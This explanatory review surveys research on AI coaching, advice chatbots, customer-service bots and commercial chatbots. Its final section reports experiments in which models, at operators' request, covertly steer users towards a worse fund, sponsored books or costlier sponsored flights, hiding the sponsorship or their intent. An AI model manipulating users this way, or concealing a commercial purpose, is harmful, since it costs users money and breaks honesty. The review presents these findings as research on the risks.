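There is less evidence about the working alliance with an AI coach. *Human coaches and AI coaching agents* (Passmore, Tee and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 office workers who had one session with a human coach and 28 who had one with Alpina, a text coach that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Clients rated the human coaches higher on every measure, including alliance. The median rating for new insights, for example, was 82.5 out of 100 for human coaches and 42.5 for Alpina. However, the researchers did not assign people at random, and the human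 coaches had recruited their own clients.

Barger's study suggests that people can bond with a coach they believe is an AI. Her 52 participants, all graduate students, each had an hour-long video call with an experienced human coach. Half saw an animated avatar, heard a slightly robotic voice and believed they were talking to an AI. Both groups reported a similar, moderately strong alliance. With 26 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, and it did not test a real AI coach. But if the result holds, Alpina's low ratings may have come more from what it wrote than from prejudice against software.

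Better evidence may come from a University of California, Berkeley trial that compares human and AI leadership coaching on the same commercial platform. Its registration, *Human vs. AI Leadership Coaching*, lists an end date of July 2027.

### Feeling accountable to a chatbot

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné tested the AI coach Leon against a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. They randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to talk to Leon, to spend at least twenty minutes answering written questions on similar topics, or only to type in their goals. Two weeks later, the 323 who had passed the attention checks and returned rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The averages were 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 for those who only typed in their goals.

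Leon did better than no support (effect size 0.33), but its advantage over the written questions was only 0.08 and not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from thinking carefully about one's goals, which people can do on paper. However, the groups of about 110 were too small to rule out a modest extra benefit from the conversation.

Talking with Leon made people feel more accountable, meaning that they would have to answer for what they did next. They scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on this measure than people who had answered the written questions. People who felt more accountable also reported more progress, and in a statistical model the increase in accountability accounted for 0.15 points of progress. This is a plausible way for a friendly, attentive chatbot to be useful, because it can seem interested in whether people follow through, while a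 form does not.

However, Schimpf and colleagues randomised the type of support, not the feeling of accountability, so motivated people may have reported both more accountability and more progress. Participants also rated their own progress, and a person who feels answerable to a coach has a reason to exaggerate how much she has done.

### Following a general assistant's advice

Many people who want personal advice ask the AI assistant they already use, without looking for a coaching product. The largest trial of this kind of advice comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the British population. Each chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. Most then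 spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o.

The researchers varied the model's instructions in three ways: whether they stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps or general advice, and whether they included personal information (the person's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers to the 16 questions). This factorial design produced eight versions of the instructions. Each option went to half of the people discussing a problem, so the researchers could test all three variations in one trial. A ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest.

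About 95% of participants completed a follow-up survey two to three weeks later. Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The hobby figure is high partly because GPT-4o also gave that group advice, about two suggestions for every five exchanges. It gave more suggestions about personal problems, so some of the 16-point gap may reflect having more advice to choose from rather than greater trust.

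Personal information raised the share of people who followed advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The other two instructions made no reliable difference.

People were most likely to follow advice about moderately serious problems, but 62% did so even when the problem was very severe. Luettgau and colleagues also used a language model to rate the stakes of the main suggestion in each conversation, based on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was. More than 60% of people followed high-stakes advice, and the rate did not reliably fall as the stakes rose. This is worrying if it means that people don't check important advice more carefully. But the researchers could not ethically assign people serious problems or risky advice, so those who received high-stakes suggestions may have differed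 from the rest, for example because they were already close to a big decision.

Harmful advice was rare. A second model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, checked every reply before the user saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or just under 1%, would have seen at least one of these. Telling GPT-4o to be careful did not reduce the rate.

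These figures depend on the judgements of professionals, whose agreement with one another ranged only from slight to fair. Because of the filter, the trial cannot show what happens when people follow harmful advice.

Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and other aspects of well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the two groups did not differ reliably, and well-being in both was roughly back to its starting level. About 6 to 8% of people had become noticeably more depressed or anxious, and this share was similar in all nine groups.

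### Why following advice may not help

Sensible advice may still change very little. Suppose a user asks about a tense relationship with her manager, and the chatbot suggests requesting a meeting. She follows the advice, but the manager may behave as before, or the relationship may take months to improve. She may also have been planning to request the meeting anyway, in which case the chatbot gets credit for something it did not cause.

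A benefit would also have been hard to detect. At the follow-up, people who said they had followed advice on a personal problem had improved by 0.11 points more on the combined score than those who had not. Even if following the advice caused this entire difference, the expected difference between the groups would be only about 0.02 points (0.16 × 0.11), because only about 16 more people in every hundred followed advice in the personal-problem groups than in the hobby group. The plausible range for the actual difference was −0.07 to 0.04, so a large lasting advantage over a chat about hobbies is unlikely, but the trial could not have detected a small benefit for the people who acted.

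It is also doubtful that following the advice caused the improvement, because the same link appeared in the hobby group and was, if anything, stronger there. People who are ready to make changes may both act on suggestions and start to feel better, whatever they talk about.

These findings all rely on participants' own accounts of what they did. Someone who went for one walk and someone who started exercising every day could both truthfully say that they had followed the advice. Some participants may have misremembered, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. A stronger trial would record people's plans before the conversation and check some of their actions afterwards, for instance with step counts or job applications.

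People who read AI advice tend to think highly of it, which counts against the simpler explanation that the lack of benefit was due to bad advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. For each request, they collected the top-voted reply, another highly rated reply, and new replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters, who did not know the source of each reply, worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, personal training and human resources. They preferred both models' replies to the top-voted human replies, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would do the most good over several months. GPT-4o scored better than the newer GPT-5 on most measures.

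The researchers call these raters experts but admit the term is loose. The raters didn't have the problems themselves and nobody tried the advice, so the ranking for long-term benefit is a prediction. Whether the advice flatters the reader and whether it is safe are separate questions, and the study did not assess safety.

Raters may also have favoured longer replies. In a second experiment, with 49 raters and 25 of the posts, Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise the top-voted human replies in two ways. Raters ranked one set of revisions, which averaged 317 words, best overall. The other set, which the model revised using earlier raters' feedback and kept to about 120 words, ranked last.

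### A student app that improved well-being

A trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, had more encouraging results. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks users how they feel, talks with them briefly and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. They asked the app group to use it at least twice a week, and students averaged about three and a half days a week.

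By the sixth week, users of the Flourish app reported more positive feelings than people on the waiting list, with an effect size of 0.33. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience rose. Mindfulness declined in the waiting-list group but held steady among app users. The app had no reliable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Many of the positive results were barely statistically significant, and the researchers tested many outcomes, so some of the gains may be due to chance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

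The results probably differ from those of Luettgau and colleagues' trial mainly because of the comparison groups, though there are likely other causes. Cachia and colleagues compared Flourish with a waiting list, whereas the hobby group in Luettgau and colleagues' trial also had a friendly chatbot to talk to. If Cachia and colleagues had given their control group an app for chatting about films, the difference between the groups might have been smaller.

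The trials also differed in how much people used the chatbot and how recently they had used it when effects were measured. Students spent roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week on Flourish, or between half an hour and two hours over the whole trial, and were still using it when they answered the last survey. Luettgau and colleagues measured the effects of a single 20-minute conversation two or three weeks later, with no further conversations in between. Flourish also gave people repeated activities, several of which involved other people. These activities may explain the changes in loneliness and belonging better than what Sunnie said.

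Finally, the two trials measured well-being differently. Cachia and colleagues reported positive feelings, loneliness and several other outcomes separately, while Luettgau and colleagues used a combined score. That score included depression and anxiety, which Flourish did not improve, so averaging could easily hide a small gain in positive feelings. To find out which explanation matters most, researchers could randomly assign students to Flourish, an equally friendly chatbot with no exercises, or a waiting list, and give all three groups the same questionnaires.

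### Advice from a model that knows the user

The four-point effect of personal information in the British trial came from a single conversation. Assistants that store earlier chats can gather much more information about a user, so the effect might grow with time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the model had no information about the user, a second received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and a third received a profile based on a long survey about the user's life, personality and interests.

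After the first session, users of both personalised versions were less willing to act on the advice than users of the non-personalised version, with effect sizes of −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the survey profile. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey-profile group, but judging by the published estimates, about half of that group's initial gap remained on the fifth day.

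The researchers suggest that people may find it presumptuous when a stranger seems to know a lot about them. This can't be the whole explanation, because users of the memory version were also less willing on the first day, when it had nothing to remember. The researchers note that both personalised versions had instructions on how to tailor replies, and that these instructions may have put people off.

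The two trials may not conflict. Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o information about the area of life each person chose to discuss, which could make the advice fit better. In the DeepMind study, the researchers chose each day's topic, and a general profile may have made replies sound more personal without making them more useful. The outcomes also differed. In one trial people reported weeks later what they had done, and in the other they reported on the same day how they felt about the advice.

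Repeated use had clearer effects than personalisation. People felt closer to the model with each session and rated it as more competent and useful, whether or not it knew anything about them. Users of the memory version and the version that knew nothing also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but those with the survey profile did not. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so some or all of these changes may have come from answering the same questions every day rather than from the conversations. The study lasted five days, which is too short to show the effects of a month with a model that seeks a personal bond.

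The chatbot's memory may have affected how much people revealed. In an exploratory analysis of the transcripts, Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details people shared rose faster with the version that had memory than with the one that had no information about them. Yet people did not describe these conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed how much they were revealing.

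## Experiments with customer-service chatbots

A coach can succeed by helping someone think, but a customer who contacts a company usually wants it to do something, such as replace a broken camera or correct a bill. Rapport can't substitute for that help, but it can make the help easier to provide. It can calm an angry customer enough for her to explain what went wrong, and encourage her to give the details the company needs. It can also make her more willing to buy from the company again.

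Experiments suggest that whether customers find a conversation pleasant is largely independent of whether it solves their problem. Language models have raised customers' ratings without reducing the number who come back with the same problem, and in another experiment they lowered ratings without increasing that number.

### What companies measure

Most companies track some version of four outcomes: resolution (whether the company solved the problem), satisfaction (how the customer rates the service), repeat contact (whether she returns with the same problem within a few days) and handover (whether a bot passes her to a person).

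Customer ratings and repeat contact can both be misleading measures of how well a chatbot works. Companies usually ask for a rating as soon as the chat ends, when the customer knows how the conversation felt but not whether the promised refund will arrive. Most customers don't respond. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, customers rated only about 15% of the chats that Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Generative AI in Action*. Companies also often use repeat contact to judge whether a problem was resolved, but customers who give up don't return, and those whose refund is on its way may write again to check.

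A low handover rate is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the bot solves problems or that customers can't get past it. In a review of human-like technology, Monteith, Glenn and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that fewer customers switch to a person after a bot fails if the bot looks and talks like a human. A company that counts only handovers would record the lower rate as a success, even if the bot never solved the customers' problems.

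### Scripted bots

Before language models, experiments on service bots mostly used scripts, and they showed that people's beliefs about machines strongly affected the results. In *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a highly structured sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When nobody told customers that the caller was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a bot reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

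In Luo and colleagues' study, customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it was just as competent. However, these were sales calls initiated by the company, and a customer waiting for a refund has more reason to cooperate with a bot. In Barger's study, where people had signed up to be coached, believing that the coach was an AI made little difference to the alliance. Luo and colleagues also found that disclosing the bot later in the call reduced the loss of sales. This helps the seller, but customers are mistaken about who is calling until the bot is disclosed.

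In one experiment from *Blame the Bot* (2022), a study of angry customers by Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Some read a version with extra details meant to make them angry, such as a delayed delivery and a long wait on hold. Everyone then used a simple chatbot that ended by promising that a representative would get in touch. Half used a version called "the Automated Customer Service Center", and the rest used "Jamie", which had a face and wrote in the first person. Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the plain version 2.58. The others rated Jamie higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

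Crolic and colleagues think this happens because a human-like bot raises people's hopes. In another experiment, people expected more of Jamie than of the other bot before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale) but afterwards thought both had done about equally well, so Jamie had disappointed them more. Anger makes people more likely to blame and punish whoever lets them down, and angry participants were less willing to buy from Jamie's company. The statistical evidence that high hopes caused this reluctance was weak. But in a final experiment, the harm disappeared when the bot warned people beforehand that it might fail, adding "so please don't get your hopes too high".

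The effect seems to be specific to anger. When Crolic and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a story meant to make people sad, participants preferred Jamie (2.53 stars against 1.90). A single chatbot manner therefore won't suit all unhappy customers.

These experiments tested human likeness rather than warmth. The researchers chose faces that people rated as neither warm nor cold, and the two versions of the bot otherwise followed the same script. The participants also only imagined being angry. Crolic and colleagues found a similar pattern in 34,639 rated chats with a telecom company's bot. Among angry customers, those who used the bot's name more often were less satisfied. But the researchers could not control who used the name, and some customers may have used it because the bot had already annoyed them.

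Han, Yin and Zhang tested warmth more directly in *Bots with Feelings*, experiments on whether bots should express positive emotion. They ran the sessions at two American business schools in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*. Cheerfulness can improve a customer's mood because emotions are contagious, but people don't expect a machine to have feelings and may react badly when it says it is delighted. Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) reports that positive emotion from a bot therefore helped less than expected. Companies also can't easily tell in advance which customers will dislike it.

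### Language models that assist human workers

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known field study of language models in customer service. It followed 5,172 support workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from American small businesses by chat. During 2020 and 2021, their company gradually introduced an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. For each chat, the assistant suggested replies that only the worker could see. Its developers had trained it to favour empathetic replies, and it had learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tended to precede good outcomes.

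Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced and least skilled gained the most. Customers also became more pleasant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used software to score the tone of messages from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and customers' average score rose by 0.18, or half a standard deviation. Requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats.

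Friendlier wording may not have caused this change. The workers' tone hardly changed (0.02 points), because it was already very positive. Empathy may still have played a part, since the score would not detect a reply that was more understanding but no more cheerful. But customers also got faster answers in more fluent English, and either could have improved their mood.

Customers were politer during chats but not noticeably more satisfied afterwards. The company measured satisfaction by subtracting the percentage of customers who would not recommend a worker from the percentage who would, and this score stayed at about 80. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which could be due to chance. The company did not randomise the main rollout, but it gave workers on the same team the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare the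 change in each worker's performance with that of colleagues who were still waiting for it.

Ni and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a randomised experiment on Taobao, where satisfaction rose but resolution did not. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new workers an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. The workers used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats. Access to the assistant raised the average rating by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. In chats where workers used the assistant because they had access, the estimated increase was 0.18 points, and the share of very low ratings fell by 5.4 percentage points from about 35%.

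The share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days stayed at about 38%, even though there was plenty of room for improvement. It probably didn't fall because the assistant changed the conversation but not what workers were allowed to do. For example, a refund might still need approval from the seller or another system. Workers replied faster and did more of the talking, while customers wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures. The higher ratings may therefore reflect speed and convenience as much as rapport.

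Among the fifth of workers with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and repeat contacts rose when they used the assistant. These workers handled several chats at once, and with the assistant they spent longer away from each one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found small declines in quality among the most skilled workers, and a company that looks only at averages would miss such declines.

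In another field experiment, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas, the benefit depended on what the customer wanted. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes how 138 workers received suggested replies during more than 250,000 conversations over a year. Their messages became more informative and offered more solutions, but empathy improved most. When customers wanted to cancel a subscription, the suggestions helped workers find out why and offer an alternative, and the customers' mood improved. Mood barely improved when customers were complaining again about a recurring fault, such as delivery problems, because better messages did not fix the fault.

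The mood of people who try to cancel is weak evidence of whether staying is good for them. Someone who phones to cancel a subscription she can't afford may enjoy the conversation and agree to stay at a discounted price that she still can't afford.

None of these three studies shows what would happen if a model answered customers alone, because workers filtered its suggestions. The workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study adopted only 38% of the suggestions they received, and the system made none when it had too little training data on a topic. A person also remained responsible for the chat and could notice when a fluent suggestion did not fit the customer's account. When a bot replaces the worker, customers see every suggestion, including those a worker would have ignored. They may also react differently to the same sympathetic sentence once they know a machine wrote it.

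### Language models that answer customers

Alibaba tested this more demanding use in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 Taobao workers supervised an AI that answered customers directly, while 345 others handled every chat themselves. The AI took only standardised requests, about 6% of all chats, and the supervising workers handled the rest. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 680,000 chats from the two weeks before the test began and the period after.

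On the standardised requests, chats became 17% shorter and ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. Customers were no more likely to return with the same problem within a week. Together with Ni and colleagues' results, this shows that ratings can move in either direction while repeat contact stays the same. Alibaba would have reached a different conclusion about whether to keep the system depending on which measure it used.

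Ratings for the chats that the workers still handled themselves rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the AI took on some of the work, leaving them more time for each customer. The average rating across all chats therefore did not change reliably, although customers who dealt with the AI were clearly less happy.

Workers could take over from the AI at any time, and monitoring software also passed chats to them when it detected a request the AI couldn't handle or a frustrated customer. Wang and colleagues compared each kind of chat with similar ones that people had handled from start to finish.

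| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No reliable change | −0.86 |
| Software passed on a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| A worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −3 points (uncertain) | −0.52 |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |

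Customers rated the chats that the AI finished alone 0.86 points lower than chats with a person, although they returned no more often afterwards. These chats were presumably the easiest, since neither the software nor the supervisor interrupted them. They were also so common that they account for most of the overall decline in ratings. Wang and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the AI's style of communication. Customers may also have resented dealing with a machine, which a warmer style would not necessarily fix.

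The laboratory study *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (Brun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared service chatbots that did and did not respond to users' emotions. Its 30 participants considered the emotion-sensitive bot more trustworthy and more competent, but it solved no more problems, which again shows a gap between satisfaction and resolution. People who overestimate a bot's competence may wait longer before asking for a person. The study is too small to show how large the effect would be among real customers. None of the language-model experiments described here varied the bot's name or voice, so the evidence on those features still comes mainly from scripted bots.

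Companies have reported much better results than these. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It said that customers were as satisfied as with human workers and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna's figures did not come from a randomised comparison, so the assistant may have received easier questions. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

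### Handing over to a person

The Taobao results suggest that handing customers over to a person works well for technical problems. The chats took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if a person had served them throughout. Handover worked badly when the software transferred customers only after they showed signs of frustration. Workers then put less effort into the problem, replying more slowly, writing less, asking fewer questions and offering fewer solutions, though their messages were about as empathetic as after other handovers.

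Wang and colleagues conclude that workers should step in earlier. Chats went better when workers chose to take over, which supports this, but the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The study matched chats on features such as the type of problem and the customer's history, but the matched customers who had talked only to people were not necessarily frustrated. Some customers in the frustrated group would have given a low rating whoever served them. Workers may also have chosen to take over the chats that looked easiest to save. A fairer test would randomly vary how soon the software brings in a worker.

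A quick reply after a handover can also backfire. In Zhang and Narayandas's experiment, customers whom a bot had just failed to help sometimes suspected that they were still talking to one, because workers with AI suggestions answered so fast. Slower replies improved these customers' mood, but a worker could probably dispel the suspicion without making them wait, by giving her name and mentioning a detail from the earlier chat. Monteith and colleagues note that companies sometimes slow a bot's replies too, but to give the false impression that a person is typing.

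Telling customers early that a person is available may also prevent some of the anger. In research by Paula Dootson and colleagues, reported by the Australian university QUT (2022), customers who knew this from the start were less likely to become aggressive after a chatbot failed.

### A delayed refund

Suppose a customer returned a coat three weeks ago and has not received her €80 refund. The warehouse has the coat, but nobody has released the payment. She writes to a bot that can look up her order but can't issue refunds. The bot apologises, agrees that three weeks is far too long, and promises to pass her message to the payments team. She feels better and gives the bot four stars. The chat ends without a handover, so the company records it as resolved. Five days later she still hasn't received the refund and has to write again.

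Now suppose she had reached a plain bot with the power to issue refunds. It asks for her order number, confirms that the coat arrived on 3 May, and tells her that the €80 it has sent to her card will arrive within three working days. She gives it three stars, perhaps because it never apologised, and has no reason to write again. A manager who compares ratings and handovers would prefer the apologetic bot, but checking a week later whether customers have their money would favour the plain one.

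Crolic and colleagues had 365 people read a story meant to make them angry and then ask a bot about a camera's features and delivery date. Some received clear answers, and others received vague information and a promise that someone would contact them. People given vague answers rated the company 4.28 out of seven if they had used a bot named Jamie with a face, and 5.06 if they had used a plain version. People given clear answers rated the company higher on average, and which bot they had used made no reliable difference. The evidence that clear answers remove the human-like bot's disadvantage was only borderline, but it fits the idea that people punish such a bot for disappointing them.

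The apologetic bot is therefore likely to cause the most trouble when the customer returns. She now has two grievances, the missing money and the broken promise, and the same apology may make her think nobody read her first message. If the bot tries to calm her by promising a date it can't guarantee, it will probably disappoint her a third time and may expose the company to legal liability.

Warmth could still help the customer. She may give her order number sooner if the chatbot asks considerately rather than curtly, and AIhub's *I am here to assist you today* (2021) describes research in which people disclosed more to chatbots that seemed more human. If she is sad rather than angry, because the coat was a gift for someone who has died, she may welcome a more personal manner. A short apology also does no harm if the refund follows in the next sentence.

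A bot that can't issue the refund should probably say so in its first reply, send the customer to someone who can, and pass on the order number and the dates so that she doesn't have to repeat them. This would raise the company's handover rate and might lower the bot's rating, but she would get her €80 sooner.

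## Experiments with chatbots that have something to sell

In *A Robot That Can Change Your Mind*, the insurance consultant Karanai Margan recommends that a bot try to sell a customer something else just after sending her a refund, on the principle that people like to return a favour. The article lists building rapport among the steps of persuasion. It also suggests that when a customer is thinking of cashing in a policy, the bot could present a loan as the better option. Karanai Margan adds that the bot should disclose its business purpose and persuade people only for their own benefit. The article gives design advice but does not test whether it works.

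The customer deals with one helper throughout, but the company decides what it promotes. She can't read the system prompt, so she can't tell whether the bot suggests a loan because it suits her, because the company wants to keep her policy on its books, or both. A company that hopes to keep her for decades has some reason not to mislead her, but only if she is likely to find out. Few savers compare their fund with the one they didn't choose, so they may not notice that an extra charge of half a percentage point a year reduces the final value of a lump sum by about 14% over thirty years.

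A company can change a chatbot's recommendations in every conversation by editing one line of the prompt, and it could also train the model to win sales. Human sales staff work for commission too, but the company has to train or pay each of them to push a product, and some may refuse. General-purpose assistants are now under similar commercial pressure. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at a rate of about $100 million a year. An advertisement beside an answer need not change the answer, but several research teams have tested what happens when the operator wants the answer itself to favour a product.

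### Two funds, one of them worse

It is usually hard to prove that a recommendation harmed someone, because most products have some advantage over their rivals. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by asking people to choose between two funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees, so there was a right answer. Each fund charged a fixed fee on every purchase and a percentage of the final value.

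Rounder fees than theirs make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that fund A takes 1 from each purchase and 3% at the end, while fund B takes 3 and 1%. Someone who puts 50 into fund A has 49 invested and keeps 97% of it. Before any market returns, the results for three amounts are:

| Amount paid in | Invested with A | Final value with A | Invested with B | Final value with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
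| 50 | 49 | 47.53 | 47 | 46.53 |
| 100 | 99 | 96.03 | 97 | 96.03 |
| 200 | 199 | 193.03 | 197 | 195.03 |

Fund A is better for amounts under 100, fund B is better for larger amounts, and the two tie at 100. Market returns can't change this order, because they multiply both results by the same number. If the index doubles, the person who paid in 50 gets 95.06 from A and 93.06 from B. B is therefore worse for her, however much risk she likes to take.

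A chatbot promoting B could truthfully tell her that B's final charge is only a third of A's, even though choosing B would leave her with less money.

In each of the experiment's six periods, participants received 100 units of experimental money, which the researchers later converted into pounds. They first decided how much to invest, then saw the exact fees and chose between two funds. One fund charged 2 units plus 9% of the investment and the other charged 6 units plus 3%, so the fees were equal at an investment of about 66.7 units. Some participants chose without advice. Others exchanged messages with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and a random draw determined which fund it promoted.

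The operator's instructions required the chatbot to write in a simple, friendly and natural way, to "subtly steer" undecided people towards its assigned fund, and never to mention that it had been assigned one. When the researchers instead asked the same model to name the better fund, it was right 99% of the time. The bad advice therefore came from the instructions, not from a misunderstanding of the fees.

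Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues also tested a chatbot presented as belonging to the investor's own bank, and human advisers who communicated by text. The table gives the share who chose the better fund with each kind of adviser.

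| Adviser | Better fund promoted | Worse fund promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The lay advisers were other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were promoting. They influenced investors in both directions, but less than the chatbots did. The professionals, who said they worked as financial advisers, came closer to matching the chatbots' influence. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and when the professionals promoted the worse fund, their results did not differ reliably from the chatbots'. The evidence that chatbots are better than professionals at selling the worse fund is therefore weak.

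The chatbot most helped the investors who needed advice and most harmed those who didn't. For some investors, the amount they chose to invest made the fund with the higher final charge the better one. Only 28.1% of them picked it without advice, but between 74% and 86% did when a chatbot promoted it. Among investors who put in larger amounts, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did after a few short messages from a chatbot promoting the other fund. Many who chose correctly on their own may have been following the rule of thumb that a lower percentage fee is better, which happened to be right for them.

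People who received bad advice were also fairly happy with it. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's advice 3.75 out of five when it promoted the worse fund and 4.08 when it promoted the better one. A bank that monitored satisfaction would see slightly lower scores rather than many complaints.

The small stakes in the experiment limit how far these results apply to real savings. At the fees and average returns that Greubel and colleagues used, the wrong fund cost an investor at most about 9 pence on average, and people may check advice more carefully when their pension is at stake. The researchers also tested the different kinds of adviser on different days instead of randomly assigning participants to all of them at the same time, so the comparison between chatbots and human advisers is less reliable than the comparison between promoted funds, which were assigned at random for every adviser.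 Adjusting for age, financial literacy and other characteristics changed the estimates very little.

### Sponsored books and flights

Most purchases have no single right choice, so sellers have more freedom to steer people without obviously cheating them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. For each person, the software treated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored.

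Talking to a chatbot made little difference to whether people chose sponsored books unless researchers told it to persuade them. On an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, 22.4% of people chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, the share was 26.8%, which was not reliably higher. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. The five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave similar results.

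The chatbots praised the sponsored books in almost every conversation, but the best predictors of success were attaching caveats to the other books and describing them blandly in a sentence or two. Someone who wants a funny novel might hear that one book is a delight from the first page and that another "has its moments", and not notice that the second description is what sways their choice. These are associations, since the models chose their own tactics and may have used more of them on people who were already interested.

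Only 22.3% of the people in the persuasion group said they noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, fewer people chose a sponsored book (40.7%), but fewer also said they noticed bias (14.6%). An operator worried about its reputation might prefer this version, which still sold far more sponsored books than the search page did.

It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could trade their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so it may also mean that one well-reviewed novel is about as good as another. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, compared with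 1.2 points among people who had used the search page. The experiment shows how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice, but the evidence that the new choice can be worse comes from the fund experiment.

In both experiments the researchers gave the models firm instructions to promote something. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead set up 23 models as travel assistants and suggested, without insisting, that they prioritise flights from certain airlines. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the alternative, but 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Among the newer models, rates ranged from 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

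The models also adjusted their recommendations to the user's apparent income, recommending the expensive flight an average of 64% of the time when the request suggested a well-paid job and 49% when it suggested a poorly paid one. This helps poorer travellers, but it also means that what people reveal about themselves can affect whether they get the best price. When users could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

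In a second test, the user asked for a specific flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. None of the models misstated the facts about either flight, but in about two-thirds of the cases where they mentioned the alternative, they didn't say it was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least willing to recommend sponsored flights, omitted this 98% of the time. A model that rarely recommends sponsored products may therefore still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does. Wu and colleagues note that hiding a sponsorship could break American rules on deceptive advertising.

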